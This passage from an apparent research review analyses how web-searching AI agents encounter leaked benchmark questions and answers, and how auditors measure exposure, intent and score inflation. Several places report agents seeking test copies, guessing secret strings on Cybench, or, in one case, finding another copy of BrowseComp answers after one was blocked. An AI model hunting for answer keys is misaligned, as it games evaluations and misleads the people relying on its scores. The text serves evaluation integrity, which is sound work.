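Dubois and colleagues describe the same problem with refusals. They searched logs for phrases such as "not able" and found a few cases, but missed many others because models worded their refusals so differently. They also note that language models are better at detecting explicit signs of a behaviour than subtle ones. An agent that shifts from researching harbours to searching for exact sentences without saying so may be harder to catch than one that writes "this is probably from a benchmark".

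Reviewer models are more likely to make mistakes on long records because they can miss material in the middle. Dubois and colleagues recommend dividing the record into smaller parts and requiring the reviewer to cite the passage behind each finding, since models sometimes report things that aren't there. If dividing a search record separates the agent's query from the page it led to, the reviewer can't connect them.

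Using several reviewers can also help. If three reviewers each independently make the wrong decision 10% of the time, the majority will be wrong 2.8% of the time. Models with the same weakness will make the same mistake, so the real improvement is likely to be smaller. CAISI combines the scores of several models, and its staff found unclear rules by checking where the models disagreed.

The choice of judge model matters too. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether a model's written reasoning agrees with its final answer. The paper compares three language models as the judge and reports that the choice "proved consequential". It then uses one judge throughout to keep all measurements on the same scale. Leakage rates from audits with different judges may likewise differ even if the agents behaved identically. Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to revalidate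 the whole set-up whenever they change the model.

Automated review is practical for large numbers of runs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* systematically analysed 6,390 logs for problems such as refusals and faulty tool use, but did not measure leakage. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* points evaluators to Inspect Scout, a free tool for building such reviews.

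### Exposure, intent and use

An auditor can try to establish whether an agent saw leaked material, whether it was looking for that material, and whether the material affected its answer. Evidence for one of these may do little to establish the others. The table shows what an auditor could conclude from four possible HarbourQA runs. "Intent" here means an attempt to find the test or a copy of it.

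| What happens in the run | Exposure | Intent | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent searches for an exact sentence from the question but finds nothing | No | Yes | No |
| An ordinary query leads to the homework thread, and the agent continues as before | Yes | No evidence | No evidence |
| An ordinary query leads to the newsletter, and the next query includes "Velmouth" | Yes | No evidence | Yes |
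| The agent searches for the dataset, opens it and repeats an answer it had already found | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

To establish exposure, an auditor needs the text that reached the agent. The overlap score and the judge model both address this. Information can also leak through text other than web pages, so an auditor who examines only web pages can miss it. In AgentHarm, another benchmark for agents, error messages displayed a file path containing "/benchmark/", which revealed that the model was being tested. Dubois and colleagues note that researchers discovered this only later.

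Evidence of intent has to come from before the exposure, and the best places to look are the agent's queries, its reasoning and the goals it gives its page-reading tool. If an agent opens a page by accident and then remarks that it resembles a benchmark, the remark shows recognition but not that the agent went looking for the page. Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to how a model reached a decision. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* tells its judge not to make claims about a model's internal processes, and a leakage audit should apply the same limit.

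CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, but agents often tried to solve tasks in unintended ways. Every model tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret string, and none succeeded. A rate based on intent can therefore be much higher than one based on exposure or use.

To check whether an agent used a suspected page, an auditor can list the names, dates and other details on the page, remove any that appeared in the question or earlier in the run, and see whether the agent used the remaining details later. If "Velmouth" first appears in the newsletter and then in the agent's next query, the agent very likely used the newsletter. LiveBrowseComp used a similar method to trace where agents got the key information in their queries, but not to study leaks.

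A trace like this can be wrong. If the port is real, the model might have known its name from training and mentioned it only after seeing the page. The trace can also miss a page that the agent used without repeating anything from it, for instance by dropping a planned search.

Wang and colleagues instead compare the agent's tentative answer at the step where a leak occurs with its answer at the next step. A switch from a wrong answer to the leaked one is strong evidence that the agent used the leak. The comparison works less well for question-context leakage, because an agent that learns the port's name may need several more searches to find the answer. The researchers also count a step without a tentative answer as wrong, which adds noise.

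The most direct way to test whether an agent used leaking pages is to block them and rerun the question. Han and colleagues reran contaminated questions with Hugging Face blocked to check whether the leaked answers had affected accuracy. For recovered sources, someone must identify the source before it can be blocked.

### What closed products leave out

All these methods depend on what the search record contains. Alibaba's agent provides its queries, the pages it visited, its summaries and its reasoning, which is one reason Wang and colleagues used it for their main experiments. The commercial agents gave them only final answers, summaries and the addresses of visited pages. They compared the text of those pages with the questions, then checked by hand whether the pages contained the answers.

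Checking the pages an agent visited can establish that one of them contains the answer. It doesn't show what the agent was searching for, which results it saw without opening, or whether it had reached its answer before visiting the page. An auditor can calculate an overlap score only for the text on the page, not for the text the agent received. Cost also limits testing. The researchers spent $200 on Gemini Deep Research alone and restricted their tests of commercial agents to 200 questions in total.

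Han and colleagues recommend that companies at least publish abridged records for such products. An abridged record could reveal more than a list of addresses, particularly if it included the queries in their original order. But the company would decide what to leave out, and it might omit the quoted search that would have revealed an agent's intent.

*Transect* (2026), a package for reviewing agents' logs, can display only the subagent work that the original log preserved. If a subagent found the Velmouth newsletter and passed on only the port's name, the main agent's log might contain the name but not its source.

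### Summaries and changing pages

Page-reading tools that summarise can hide a leak even in an open record. Suppose an agent opens the HarbourQA dataset page and asks its page reader what kind of business complained about the siren. The reader returns only "The business was a dairy." The agent has received the leaked answer, but the sentence doesn't contain the question, so its overlap score is close to zero and it fails the judge's first condition. Of Wang and colleagues' three checks, only the address pattern would flag this step.

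An auditor who scores the original page instead of the extract may count a question as leaked when the agent never saw it. For example, a forum page might contain 200 exam questions, including the test question, while the reader returned only a paragraph about an unrelated one. To distinguish text that was on the page from text that reached the agent, the record needs to include both the full page and the extract. Wang and colleagues call the text they scored "retrieved content", which could mean either.

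Pages also change after the run. If someone answers the homework thread a week later, an auditor who opens it then will find what looks like answer leakage, although the agent saw only the question. If the forum deletes the thread, the auditor may find no evidence. To protect the benchmark, Han and colleagues asked for unauthorised copies of Humanity's Last Exam on Hugging Face to be removed or restricted, and they note that this may make their results harder to reproduce.

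Evaluators can avoid this by saving the text of every page when the agent opens it, along with the search results and the date. They can't do this for a closed product that lists only the page addresses after it has finished. They could download the pages as soon as the list appears, but a page that varies by country or requires a login may still differ from what the agent read.

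## How often it happens and what it does to scores on medical benchmarks

Most of the evidence on how often agents recover a question's wording comes from one experiment. Wang and colleagues gave 6,803 medical questions to Tongyi DeepResearch, Alibaba's open agent, and ran their detectors on all of its roughly 75,000 turns. They also ran the agent without web search and did smaller checks on three commercial agents.

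The questions come from six benchmarks, including MedQA, MedMCQA, Medbullets and the medical part of MMLU, which were mentioned earlier. The fifth, MedXpertQA, dates from 2025 and uses licensing and specialty board exams. The sixth, HLE-149, is a vetted set of 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. It appears to be the set that the research organisation FutureHouse released after finding that about 29% of the exam's biology and chemistry questions had incorrect or misleading answers, as described in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading*. Vetting matters for leakage because an agent that copies a wrong answer key gets marks it would not get by researching the question honestly.

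Wang and colleagues dropped the shorter half of the questions in MMLU and MedMCQA, which they thought were more likely to test simple recall. The leakage rates for these two benchmarks therefore apply only to the longer questions, which give a search engine more text to match.

### How often the agent found the wording

In the table, "wording but no answer" means that the agent recovered the question's text during the run but never retrieved the marked answer. The last column counts every question with answer leakage, including those where the agent also found a copy without the answer.

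| Benchmark | Questions | Average turns | Wording but no answer | Marked answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 15.9 | 115 (5.5%) | 507 (24.3%) |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 6.6 | 16 (1.3%) | 34 (2.7%) |
| MMLU, medical part | 544 | 6.2 | 6 (1.1%) | 42 (7.7%) |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9.9 | 5 (1.7%) | 9 (3.0%) |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 14.2 | 3 (2.0%) | 3 (2.0%) |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 10.2 | 0 | 23 (0.9%) |
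| All six | 6,803 | 11.0 | 145 (2.1%) | 618 (9.1%) |

The agent found the wording without the answer for 145 questions, or 2.1% overall, and 115 of those were from MedMCQA. On the other five benchmarks combined, the rate was 0.6% (30 of 4,714 questions).

Answer leakage was more common than question-context leakage on every benchmark except HLE-149, where the two were equally common. That makes sense for exam questions, since most websites that print them also print the answers.

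Wang and colleagues attribute the high rates on the older benchmarks to the years that websites have had to copy and index them. MedMCQA also had the longest runs, with 2.4 times as many turns per question as MedQA. But run length explains only part of the difference between the two benchmarks, because 1.7% of turns on MedMCQA recovered unanswered wording, compared with 0.5% on MedQA.

Metadata leakage was far more frequent. The agent received at least one suspicious address for 3,280 questions (48%), although the address patterns are so broad that some of these must be chance matches. None of the figures include source documents that share little text with the question, because the overlap score can't detect them.

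### Lower accuracy with the wording than without it

On MedMCQA and MedQA, the agent did worse on questions where it found some of the original wording than on questions where it found none. One would expect the opposite if the recovered wording helped.

| Benchmark | No leakage detected | Metadata only | Wording but no answer | Marked answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 90.2% | 84.4% | 61.7% (71 of 115) | 94.9% (481 of 507) |
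| MedQA | 92.8% | 88.0% | 68.8% (11 of 16) | 97.1% (33 of 34) |
| MMLU, medical part | 94.2% | 94.7% | 100% (6 of 6) | 97.6% (41 of 42) |
| Medbullets | 74.4% | 80.2% | 60% (3 of 5) | 88.9% (8 of 9) |
| HLE-149 | 20.8% | 27.3% | 0% (0 of 3) | 100% (3 of 3) |
| MedXpertQA | 37.6% | 44.3% | No questions | 73.9% (17 of 23) |

Only MedMCQA has enough questions where the agent found the wording but no answer to support a conclusion. The agent got 61.74% of these right, compared with 84.37% of the questions where it had seen only suspicious addresses. The 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about 13 to 32 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. On MedQA, the corresponding figures are 68.75% and 88.03%, but the first is based on only 16 questions, and its interval runs from 41% to 89%. Three more correct answers would have nearly closed the gap. The other benchmarks have six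 or fewer such questions each.

The agent scored 23 points lower on questions where it found a copy of the question online. This is probably because it searches longer on questions it finds hard, and a longer search has more chances to find a copy. Seeing the question again is unlikely to have made its answers worse.

An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an agent takes 5 turns on each of 100 easy questions and gets 95% right, and takes 30 turns on each of 100 hard ones and gets 50% right. On every turn it has a 1% chance of opening a copy of the question without the answer, and seeing the copy doesn't affect its response. It will find a copy for about 5 of the easy questions and 26 of the hard ones. Its accuracy will be 57% on questions where it found a copy and 75% on the rest, an 18-point gap that the copies did not cause.

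Other teams' results support the premise that long runs more often end in wrong answers. In *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025), an agent averaged 17.5% accuracy on runs with more than 40 tool calls and did better on shorter ones. *SearchSwarm* (2026) found that an agent's correct answers on BrowseComp mostly came after 3 to 5 turns of the main model, while its wrong answers had a second peak at around 20 to 30 turns. *SearchSwarm* attributes similar patterns in subagent calls to harder questions. Neither experiment measured leakage.

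Long searches may also cause some of the errors. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DEEPMED*, a separate project on medical search agents, that too much searching fills the model's input with noise and makes it keep rechecking information it already has. If so, the agent's accuracy would fall as the run went on even if all questions were equally hard. Either way, the unanswered copy would be a sign of a long search, not the cause of the wrong answer.

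Epidemiologists have faced the same problem. Patients who caught COVID-19 in English hospitals stayed 15 days longer than patients who didn't, but *Estimation of the impact of hospital-onset SARS-CoV-2 infections on length of stay* estimated that the infection itself added less than 2 days. Most of these patients were already long-stayers, who had been in hospital for 8 days on average before their first positive test and so had more time to catch the virus.

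This explanation doesn't fit every column of the table. On MedXpertQA, HLE-149 and Medbullets, the agent did better on questions with metadata leakage alone than on questions with no detected leakage, though longer searches should have made suspicious addresses more common on hard questions there too. Run lengths for each group would help test the explanation, but the published averages are for whole benchmarks. The agent's accuracy without web search on the same 115 MedMCQA questions would also help, and Wang and colleagues' data should contain it, since they ran the agent without search. If the agent without search got, say, 45% of those questions right and 72% of the whole benchmark, that would show directly that those questions were hard.

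### Higher accuracy on the next turn

A different comparison seems to show the opposite. Wang and colleagues checked the agent's tentative answer on each turn where it recovered a question's wording without the answer, and again on the next turn. On MedMCQA, accuracy rose from 14.24% to 25.66% over 569 such turns. It rose from 4.55% to 22.73% on MedQA (44 turns) and from 18.52% to 48.15% on MMLU (27 turns). For answer leakage on MedMCQA, accuracy rose much more, from 19.25% to 79.45%.

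This comparison follows the same question from one turn to the next, so it avoids the problem of hard questions. But a turn without a tentative answer counts as wrong, and most turns in a search probably don't have one. That would explain why accuracy was only 26% on the turn after the page, while the agent's final accuracy was 62% even on the MedMCQA questions where it never found an answer. So the increase could mean that the agent gave better answers, or only that it answered more often.

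The figures for metadata leakage suggest that the second effect is large. On MedMCQA, accuracy fell from 27.71% to 16.62% on the turn after a suspicious address appeared in the search results, and it fell on the other five benchmarks too. Seeing an address is unlikely to make an agent lose medical knowledge. The agent probably opens a page after a search without stating an answer, and is more likely to state one after reading the page. This pattern alone would make accuracy fall after searches and rise after page visits, whether or not anything had leaked. A fair test would compare the rise after a copy of the question without its answer with the rise after an ordinary medical page at the same stage of a run.

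Missed answers could also account for the rise. The 11-point increase on MedMCQA amounts to 65 more correct turns. If the judge model detected 83.3% of answer leaks there, as it did in the hand-checked part of Medbullets, it would have missed about 154. If all of those were among the 569 turns with unanswered wording, and each raised accuracy as much as a detected leak did, they would add about 93 correct turns, more than the 65 observed. Nobody measured how many leaks the judge actually missed on MedMCQA.

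### Hazard ratios for a correct answer

Wang and colleagues also used the Cox model, which takes account of when the agent found each page. They had used it to estimate how often wording leads on to answers. Here the event is the agent's first correct tentative answer, and the model has three predictors instead of one:

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\, e^{\beta_1 x_1(t) + \beta_2 x_2(t) + \beta_3 x_3(t)}$$

The predictors $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ start at 0 and switch to 1 once the agent encounters metadata leakage, question-context leakage and answer leakage, respectively. Each predictor's hazard ratio ($e^{\beta_1}$, $e^{\beta_2}$ or $e^{\beta_3}$) compares runs with and without that kind of leakage, holding the other two kinds fixed. A ratio above 1 means that a first correct answer is more likely at any given turn after the leak.

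*Survival Analysis Part II*, a tutorial for medical researchers, explains that the baseline $h_0(t)$ can have any shape. We therefore don't have to assume that correct answers arrive at a steady rate during a run.

| Benchmark | Hazard ratio after wording (95% interval) | Hazard ratio after marked answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.64 (0.43–0.97) | 4.21 (2.89–6.13) |
| MedMCQA | 0.72 (0.63–0.82) | 2.27 (2.03–2.53) |
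| MMLU, medical part | 0.78 (0.47–1.28) | 2.21 (1.54–3.18) |
| HLE-149 | 0.94 (0.29–3.11) | 8.92 (2.46–32.35) |
| Medbullets | 1.10 (0.57–2.10) | 2.20 (0.99–4.86) |
| MedXpertQA | 2.99 (0.41–22.05) | 2.49 (1.53–4.05) |

All six ratios for answer leakage are above 2, as one would expect, and only the Medbullets interval includes 1 (no effect). For recovered wording, the ratios run from 0.64 to 2.99. Only two differ clearly from 1, and both are below it. The 2.99 for MedXpertQA comes from one turn on one question, so it can be ignored.

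Taken literally, the MedMCQA ratio means that finding the wording made the agent 28% less likely to reach its first correct answer on any given later turn. The Cox model deals with the hospital problem because it compares runs at the same turn and treats a question as exposed only after the agent has opened the page. But it doesn't account for question difficulty, and two questions that are both unsolved at turn 10 can still differ a lot in difficulty.

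For example, suppose that at turn 10 an agent has a 20% chance of reaching the right answer to an easy question on its next turn, and a 5% chance for a hard one. Among the runs that have found a copy of the wording, 80% are on hard questions. Among the others, 50% are. If the wording has no effect at all, the hazard ratio is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.20}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.080}{0.125} = 0.64,$$

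the same as the published figure for MedQA. If the wording raised the chance of success by a quarter on every question, the ratio would still be only 0.80. A ratio below 1 is therefore compatible with wording that helps.

A subtler bias works in the same direction. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* discusses Hernán's argument that an unmeasured risk factor distorts hazard ratios over time, even when the exposure has a constant effect. In medicine, a harmful exposure removes frail patients sooner, so the exposed patients who remain are unusually robust and the exposure starts to look harmless. In these runs, if the wording helps the agent solve the easier questions quickly, those questions drop out of the comparison and the hardest ones remain. The hazard ratio then drifts towards 1 and can fall below it.

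Metadata leakage had ratios below 1 on five of the six benchmarks, including 0.45 on MMLU. These ratios more plausibly reflect a statistical model that hasn't fully separated leakage from question difficulty and how the search unfolds. Pursuing a dataset page might distract an agent a little, but seeing a web address seems unlikely to halve its chance of success.

### The most that the wording could have added

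The data can't establish the effect of recovered wording, but they do limit how much it could have changed the scores in the runs where the agent never retrieved an answer. On MedMCQA, the agent answered 71 of those 115 questions correctly. If it would have got every one of them wrong without the wording, then the wording added

$$\frac{71}{2089} = 3.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

to its score. At the other extreme, if the wording caused all 44 wrong answers, it cost the agent 2.1 points. The true effect of the copies that the detector counted must lie between these limits.

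Leakage could have raised the agent's score by at most 1.1 points on MMLU, 1.0 on Medbullets, 0.9 on MedQA and zero on HLE-149 and MedXpertQA. Over all six benchmarks, the agent got 91 affected questions right, or 1.3% of the total. These limits are too high, because the agent would surely have got some of those questions right anyway. On MedMCQA, guessing at random among four options would have given it about 29 of the 115 affected questions, which lowers the limit to 2.0 points.

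The calculation leaves out indirect help. On 183 further MedMCQA questions, the agent found both an unanswered copy and the marked answer, and it got 165 of them right. If the unanswered copy led it to the answer every time, and it would otherwise have failed on all of them, the limit rises to 11.3 points. That is far too high to be a realistic estimate, but it shows that an unanswered copy could raise scores more by leading the agent to the answer than through its wording alone.

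Agents that found the wording found answers more often. On MedMCQA, the agent retrieved the marked answer on 61% of the questions where it had found a page with the wording but no answer, compared with 26% of those where it had only seen suspicious web addresses. These percentages don't account for which page the agent found first. The hazard ratios of 2.50 to 6.74 for the step from wording to answer do, but they have the weakness discussed earlier, that widely copied questions appear on more pages of both kinds.

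The agent often did not need this intermediate step. Wang and colleagues used Kaplan–Meier curves to track runs after the first suspicious address. These curves estimate how likely an event is to have happened by each later turn, allowing for runs that end early. Across the benchmarks, the agent was more likely to reach a marked answer than an unanswered copy, especially on MMLU and MedMCQA.

Other differences between tests can be larger than 3.4 points. The same Alibaba agent scored 75.21% on MedMCQA in *DEEPMED* and 87.34% in Wang and colleagues' tests. The two projects ran separate search set-ups and may have used different questions, since Wang and colleagues kept only the longer half. Nobody has shown that leakage explains any of the 12-point difference.

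### Where "up to 4%" may come from

Wang and colleagues report in their abstract that search-time contamination can inflate performance by up to 4%. Judging from the published scores, this figure most likely comes from HLE-149, where the agent scored 24.83% on all questions and 20.78% on those without metadata leakage. The difference of 4.05 points is the largest such gap among the six benchmarks. If so, the figure does not isolate the effect of finding leaked material, or more specifically leaked wording.

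If the 4% figure is right, it is still very weak evidence about question-context leakage. The agent found the wording but no answer on three HLE-149 questions and got all three wrong. It found the marked answer on another three and got those right. Even if it would have missed all three without the answers, they account for only 2.0 points of the gap. The rest comes from questions on which the agent saw only a suspicious address.

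The groups are also small. The agent got 16 of 77 questions right without metadata leakage and 21 of 72 with it. A 95% confidence interval for the 4.05-point difference runs from roughly −3 to +11, so the true difference could easily be zero.

The same comparison gives a strange result on MedMCQA, where answers leaked most often. The agent scored 2.9 points lower on the full set than on the questions without metadata leakage, which would mean that leakage reduced its score. Wang and colleagues recognise that suspicious addresses alone don't show whether an agent benefited, and they contrast their mixed results with the conclusions Han and colleagues drew from matching Hugging Face addresses.

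Removing only the questions with answer leakage gives a more useful estimate. The agent's score then falls by 2.5 points on MedMCQA, 1.5 on HLE-149 and less than half a point on each of the other four. (The MedMCQA drop is measured from 87.2%, the score implied by the group results, rather than the reported 87.3%.) This still assumes that the agent would have done as well on the leaked questions as on the others. If it would instead have scored 72.47% on the leaked MedMCQA questions, matching its MedMCQA score without search, leaked answers added 5.4 points to its overall MedMCQA score.

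Most of the benefit of search seems to come from something other than leakage. Web access raised the agent's score by 14.9 points on MedMCQA, where answers leaked on a quarter of the questions. But it also raised the score by 12.2 points on MedXpertQA, where the detectors found leaked answers on fewer than 1% of the questions and never found a question's wording without its answer.

### Gemini, Step and Valyu

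Wang and colleagues gave the first 100 MedQA questions to the commercial deep research agents Gemini, Step and Valyu to see whether other agents had the same problem. They lacked full search records, so they could check only the pages the agents had visited. They counted only answer leakage, so there are no figures for leakage of a question's wording alone.

| Agent | Answer leakage | Score without search | Score with search |
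|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 60% | 97% | 99% |
| Step | 9% | 92% | 93% |
| Valyu | 0% | Not available | 87% |

Gemini visited a page with the marked answer for 60 of the 100 questions, but it scored only two points higher with search than without. It could have gained at most three points, because it answered almost all the questions correctly without search. A high leakage rate therefore doesn't imply a large effect on the score, but the same leakage could raise scores more on a harder benchmark.

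Gemini's 60% is also far above the 2.7% that the researchers found for Alibaba's agent on the whole of MedQA, even though both agents search Google. Gemini may open more pages. The measurements may also differ, because an answer on a visited page doesn't always reach the agent. Wang and colleagues suggest that Step's search service is more oriented towards Chinese and finds fewer English copies.

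Despite its 0% result, Valyu's search can still leak answers. Wang and colleagues give two conflicting rates for its answer leakage on PubMedQA, 78% and 65%. Both are far higher than any rate they measured for recovered wording, which shows how much more serious leakage can become when the source itself is searchable.

### Planting the answer on purpose

Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, criticise comparisons like those above because the questions that agents happen to find online may be easier or harder than the rest. Researchers can avoid this problem by running an experiment in which they choose which questions leak. Luo and Peng also point out that any extra source can change an agent's behaviour, even if its content is wrong.

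They therefore ran each question under three conditions. In the first, the agent could search only the permitted documents. In the second, one document also contained a sentence with the correct answer. In the third, the same sentence contained a wrong answer of a similar type and length. For example, a HarbourQA document might say "The business that complained was a dairy" in one run and "a brewery" in the other. A difference between these two runs can't come from the question's difficulty or the extra text, because both are the same.

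Luo and Peng tested three small open models on 135 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark based on Wikipedia. The models scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the correct sentence than with the wrong one. Luo and Peng acknowledge that some of that difference may be because the wrong sentence lowered scores, not because the correct one raised them.

They also split the planted answer between two documents, so that neither was enough alone. In the siren example, one document might say that the complaint came from "business K-17" and another that K-17 was a dairy. On 36 questions, the correct pair beat the wrong pair by 11.8 points for one model and 14.6 for another. An agent can evidently combine two pages that would each look harmless to a detector checking one page at a time. This is still answer leakage, because the pages together contain the answer.

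The experiment also bears on Wang and colleagues' claim that leakage can change how models rank. In Wang and colleagues' own checks, Gemini stayed ahead of Step with or without search. Luo and Peng found that the larger of two models from the same family led by 5.0 points without planted answers. When both models were given planted correct answers, it trailed by 0.6 points, too small a gap to tell which was better. The leaked answers hid a real difference in ability but didn't clearly reverse the ranking.

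The same design would work for question-context leakage. One run would include a forum page with the exact question and no reply, and the other a page of the same length with an unanswered question on a related subject. The difference in scores would measure the effect of seeing the exact wording, regardless of how hard the question is.

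## What changes when the pages are blocked

Evaluators can plant an answer to see what a page adds to a run, or they can block the pages that leaked, ask the same question again and check whether the answer changes. Scale AI, the *Glasseek* team and Anthropic have all published results from blocked reruns. All three tests mainly concern leaked answers, so their figures don't measure what an agent gains from recovering only a question's wording or source.

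### Comparing a question with itself

When Wang and colleagues compared questions that leaked with questions that didn't, they assumed that the two groups were about equally hard. Suppose an agent's accuracy on the leaked questions is $L_1$ with the leak and would be $L_0$ without it, and its accuracy on the other questions is $U$. The comparison then measures

$$L_1 - U = (L_1 - L_0) + (L_0 - U).$$

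The effect of the leak is $L_1 - L_0$. The remainder, $L_0 - U$, is the difference in difficulty between the two groups. If the leaked questions are harder, it is negative and hides part of the effect. A blocked rerun measures $L_0$ directly, so it doesn't matter how hard the other questions are. (The hazard ratios for the medical benchmarks don't have this advantage, because they also compare different questions.)

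The rerun has to use the same agent, tools, turn limit and instructions, because a difference in any of them could explain a change in the answer. It should also block only the leaking pages. Blocking a whole website may remove legitimate sources too, which would make the leak look more helpful than it was. If too few pages are blocked, the agent may find the same answer elsewhere, and the leak would look less helpful than it was. The Decoder reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't read one copy of the BrowseComp answers, it found another.

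Repeated runs are necessary because an agent doesn't always give the same answer twice. If it gets a question right 70% of the time, it will go from right to wrong between two runs 21% of the time, even with nothing blocked. Suppose researchers run $n$ questions $m$ times each with the pages available and $m$ times with them blocked. If $p$ is the average accuracy, the 95% margin of error on the change is at most about

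$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{nm}}.$$

For 30 questions and an accuracy of 60%, this is 25 percentage points with one run under each condition and 8 points with ten.

### Perplexity's agents without Hugging Face

Han and colleagues tested three Perplexity agents in May and June 2025. They chose Perplexity because its agents let users exclude websites, search only certain websites or set a date limit. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions). The table shows how often each agent retrieved a page whose address looked like a Hugging Face copy of the benchmark.

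| Benchmark | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 84 of 2,500 (3.36%) | 86 of 2,497 (3.44%) | 80 of 2,379 (3.36%) |
| SimpleQA | 52 of 4,326 (1.20%) | 48 of 4,326 (1.11%) | 43 of 4,326 (0.99%) |
| GPQA | 42 of 1,792 (2.34%) | 34 of 1,792 (1.90%) | 74 of 1,781 (4.15%) |

Han and colleagues summarise these rates as about 3% of questions, which is closest to the rate for Humanity's Last Exam. The rate across the whole table is 2.1% (543 of 25,719). Each of the 448 GPQA questions was run four times, and the GPQA row is a count of runs, so Sonar Pro's 42 cases could come from as few as 11 questions.

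The first analysis compared accuracy on the flagged questions with accuracy on the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro's accuracy was over 10 points higher on the flagged questions, and Sonar Deep Research's was about 20 points higher. On GPQA, the agents did no better on the flagged questions, and sometimes slightly worse.

When the flagged questions were rerun with all of Hugging Face blocked, accuracy on them fell by about 15%. The rerun also showed an effect for Sonar Deep Research on GPQA, where the first comparison had shown no benefit. The flagged GPQA questions were probably harder than the others, which would have hidden the help from the leaked answers.

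Han and colleagues don't say whether the 15% is in percentage points. If it is, the leaks added about 0.5 points to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam (3.4% of 15). That is small, although they point out that OpenAI's o3 led o4-mini on this benchmark by only 2.2 points.

So few questions were flagged that chance could have affected the results. For 84 questions with one run under each condition, the margin of error could be as large as 15 points. Han and colleagues mention repeated runs only for GPQA, so the pattern across agents and benchmarks is better evidence than any single result.

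The block also removed some legitimate pages and missed some leaked ones. Hugging Face hosts models and software as well as datasets, so an agent working on a machine-learning question could have lost a legitimate source, while copies of the questions remained available on other websites. The first error would make the leak's effect look larger than it is, and the second would make it look smaller, but nobody has measured either. Rerunning a sample of unflagged questions with Hugging Face blocked would at least show how much the loss of legitimate pages matters.

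### Five search conditions

Han and colleagues also ran the full benchmarks with different restrictions on what the agents could search.

| Condition | What the agent could search |
|---|---|
| Default | The whole web |
| No Search | Nothing |
| Blocked HF | Everything except Hugging Face |
| Only HF | Only Hugging Face |
| Date Cutoff | Pages from up to the day before the benchmark's release |

Search made a large difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where Sonar Deep Research roughly tripled its score, and on SimpleQA, where its score more than doubled. Scores on GPQA barely changed under any condition, which suggests that the models could answer most of those questions from what they already knew. Blocking Hugging Face lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA only modestly, as expected given how few questions had a flagged page.

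The date cutoff also lowered scores on those two benchmarks, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on Humanity's Last Exam. But the scores stayed well above the scores without search and the scores with Hugging Face alone. Most of the benefit of web search evidently didn't depend on pages that appeared after the benchmark.

A date cutoff removes copies of a question but usually leaves its source. If HarbourQA came out in March 2026, the cutoff would remove the dataset page and any later homework thread, but not the Velmouth newsletter, which was published years earlier. The gap between Date Cutoff and No Search therefore includes any help the agent got from older source documents, but also any help it got from textbooks, encyclopedias and unrelated papers.

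Suppose an agent scored 10% without search, 22% when it could search only pages from before a cutoff date, and 30% with unrestricted search. Older source documents could account for at most 12 points, provided that search didn't also make the agent get other questions wrong. They might account for almost none of those points if the agent gained them through ordinary reading. The other 8 points would come from newer pages, which might be copies of the test or new research.

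SimpleQA offers a slightly cleaner comparison because its makers intended every question to be answerable from knowledge available before the end of 2023. Agents shouldn't have needed newer pages, yet their scores fell when those pages were blocked. Leaked copies of the questions could explain the drop, but so could newer pages that repeat old facts in a form easier to find.

The filter may also have lowered scores for a reason unrelated to leakage, by dropping some legitimate old pages. Perplexity told the researchers that missing dates could make results incomplete for older pages as well as newer ones.

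### BrowseComp with the leaks filtered out

*Glasseek* found larger effects for some agents. It ran five open models on BrowseComp, identified the runs with external leakage, and measured accuracy before and after turning on its defences. The defences filter search queries, search results and pages, and restrict the agent's access to local files.

| Model | Overall accuracy, before and after | Overall drop | Runs with leakage | Accuracy on those runs, before and after |
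|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.3% → 70.8% | 0.5 | 2.1% | 77.8% → 51.9% |
| Apodex-mini | 64.2% → 64.1% | 0.1 | 3.3% | 81.0% → 76.2% |
| Agents-A1 | 63.4% → 58.3% | 5.1 | 11.2% | 91.6% → 46.5% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 68.6% → 65.9% | 2.7 | 9.3% | 89.1% → 62.2% |
| BigBang-V1 | 70.2% → 69.6% | 0.6 | 4.8% | 86.9% → 75.4% |

The overall drop should equal the share of runs with leakage multiplied by the fall in accuracy on those runs. For Agents-A1, that is

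$$0.112 \times (91.6 - 46.5) = 0.112 \times 45.1 \approx 5.1 \text{ points}.$$

Leaks made a difference of about 0.5 points (0.021 × 25.9) to DeepSeek-V4-Flash's overall score. The difference was considerable on the questions where leaks occurred, but there were few of those questions.

The percentages convert to approximate counts if each model had one scored run on each of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. On that assumption, leakage affected about 142 questions for Agents-A1, which got 64 fewer of them right with the defences on. DeepSeek went from 21 right answers to 14 on 27 affected questions. Apodex-mini went from 34 to 32 on 42, a difference that could easily be chance.

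For four of the five models, the multiplication reproduces the reported drop to within rounding; for XYZ-Aquila-mini, it gives 2.5 points instead of 2.7. A match this close would be unlikely if the team had rerun all 1,266 questions, because some answers to the unaffected ones would have changed by chance. The team therefore probably reran only the leaked questions and kept the other results. This isolates the effect on the leaked questions but doesn't show whether the defences also block useful pages for other questions. They may well do so, since they cover GitHub repositories and any search result with certain keywords.

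The same table shows how misleading a comparison between leaked and unleaked questions can be. Agents-A1's accuracy on the unleaked questions was

$$U = \frac{63.4 - 0.112 \times 91.6}{1 - 0.112} \approx 59.8\%.$$

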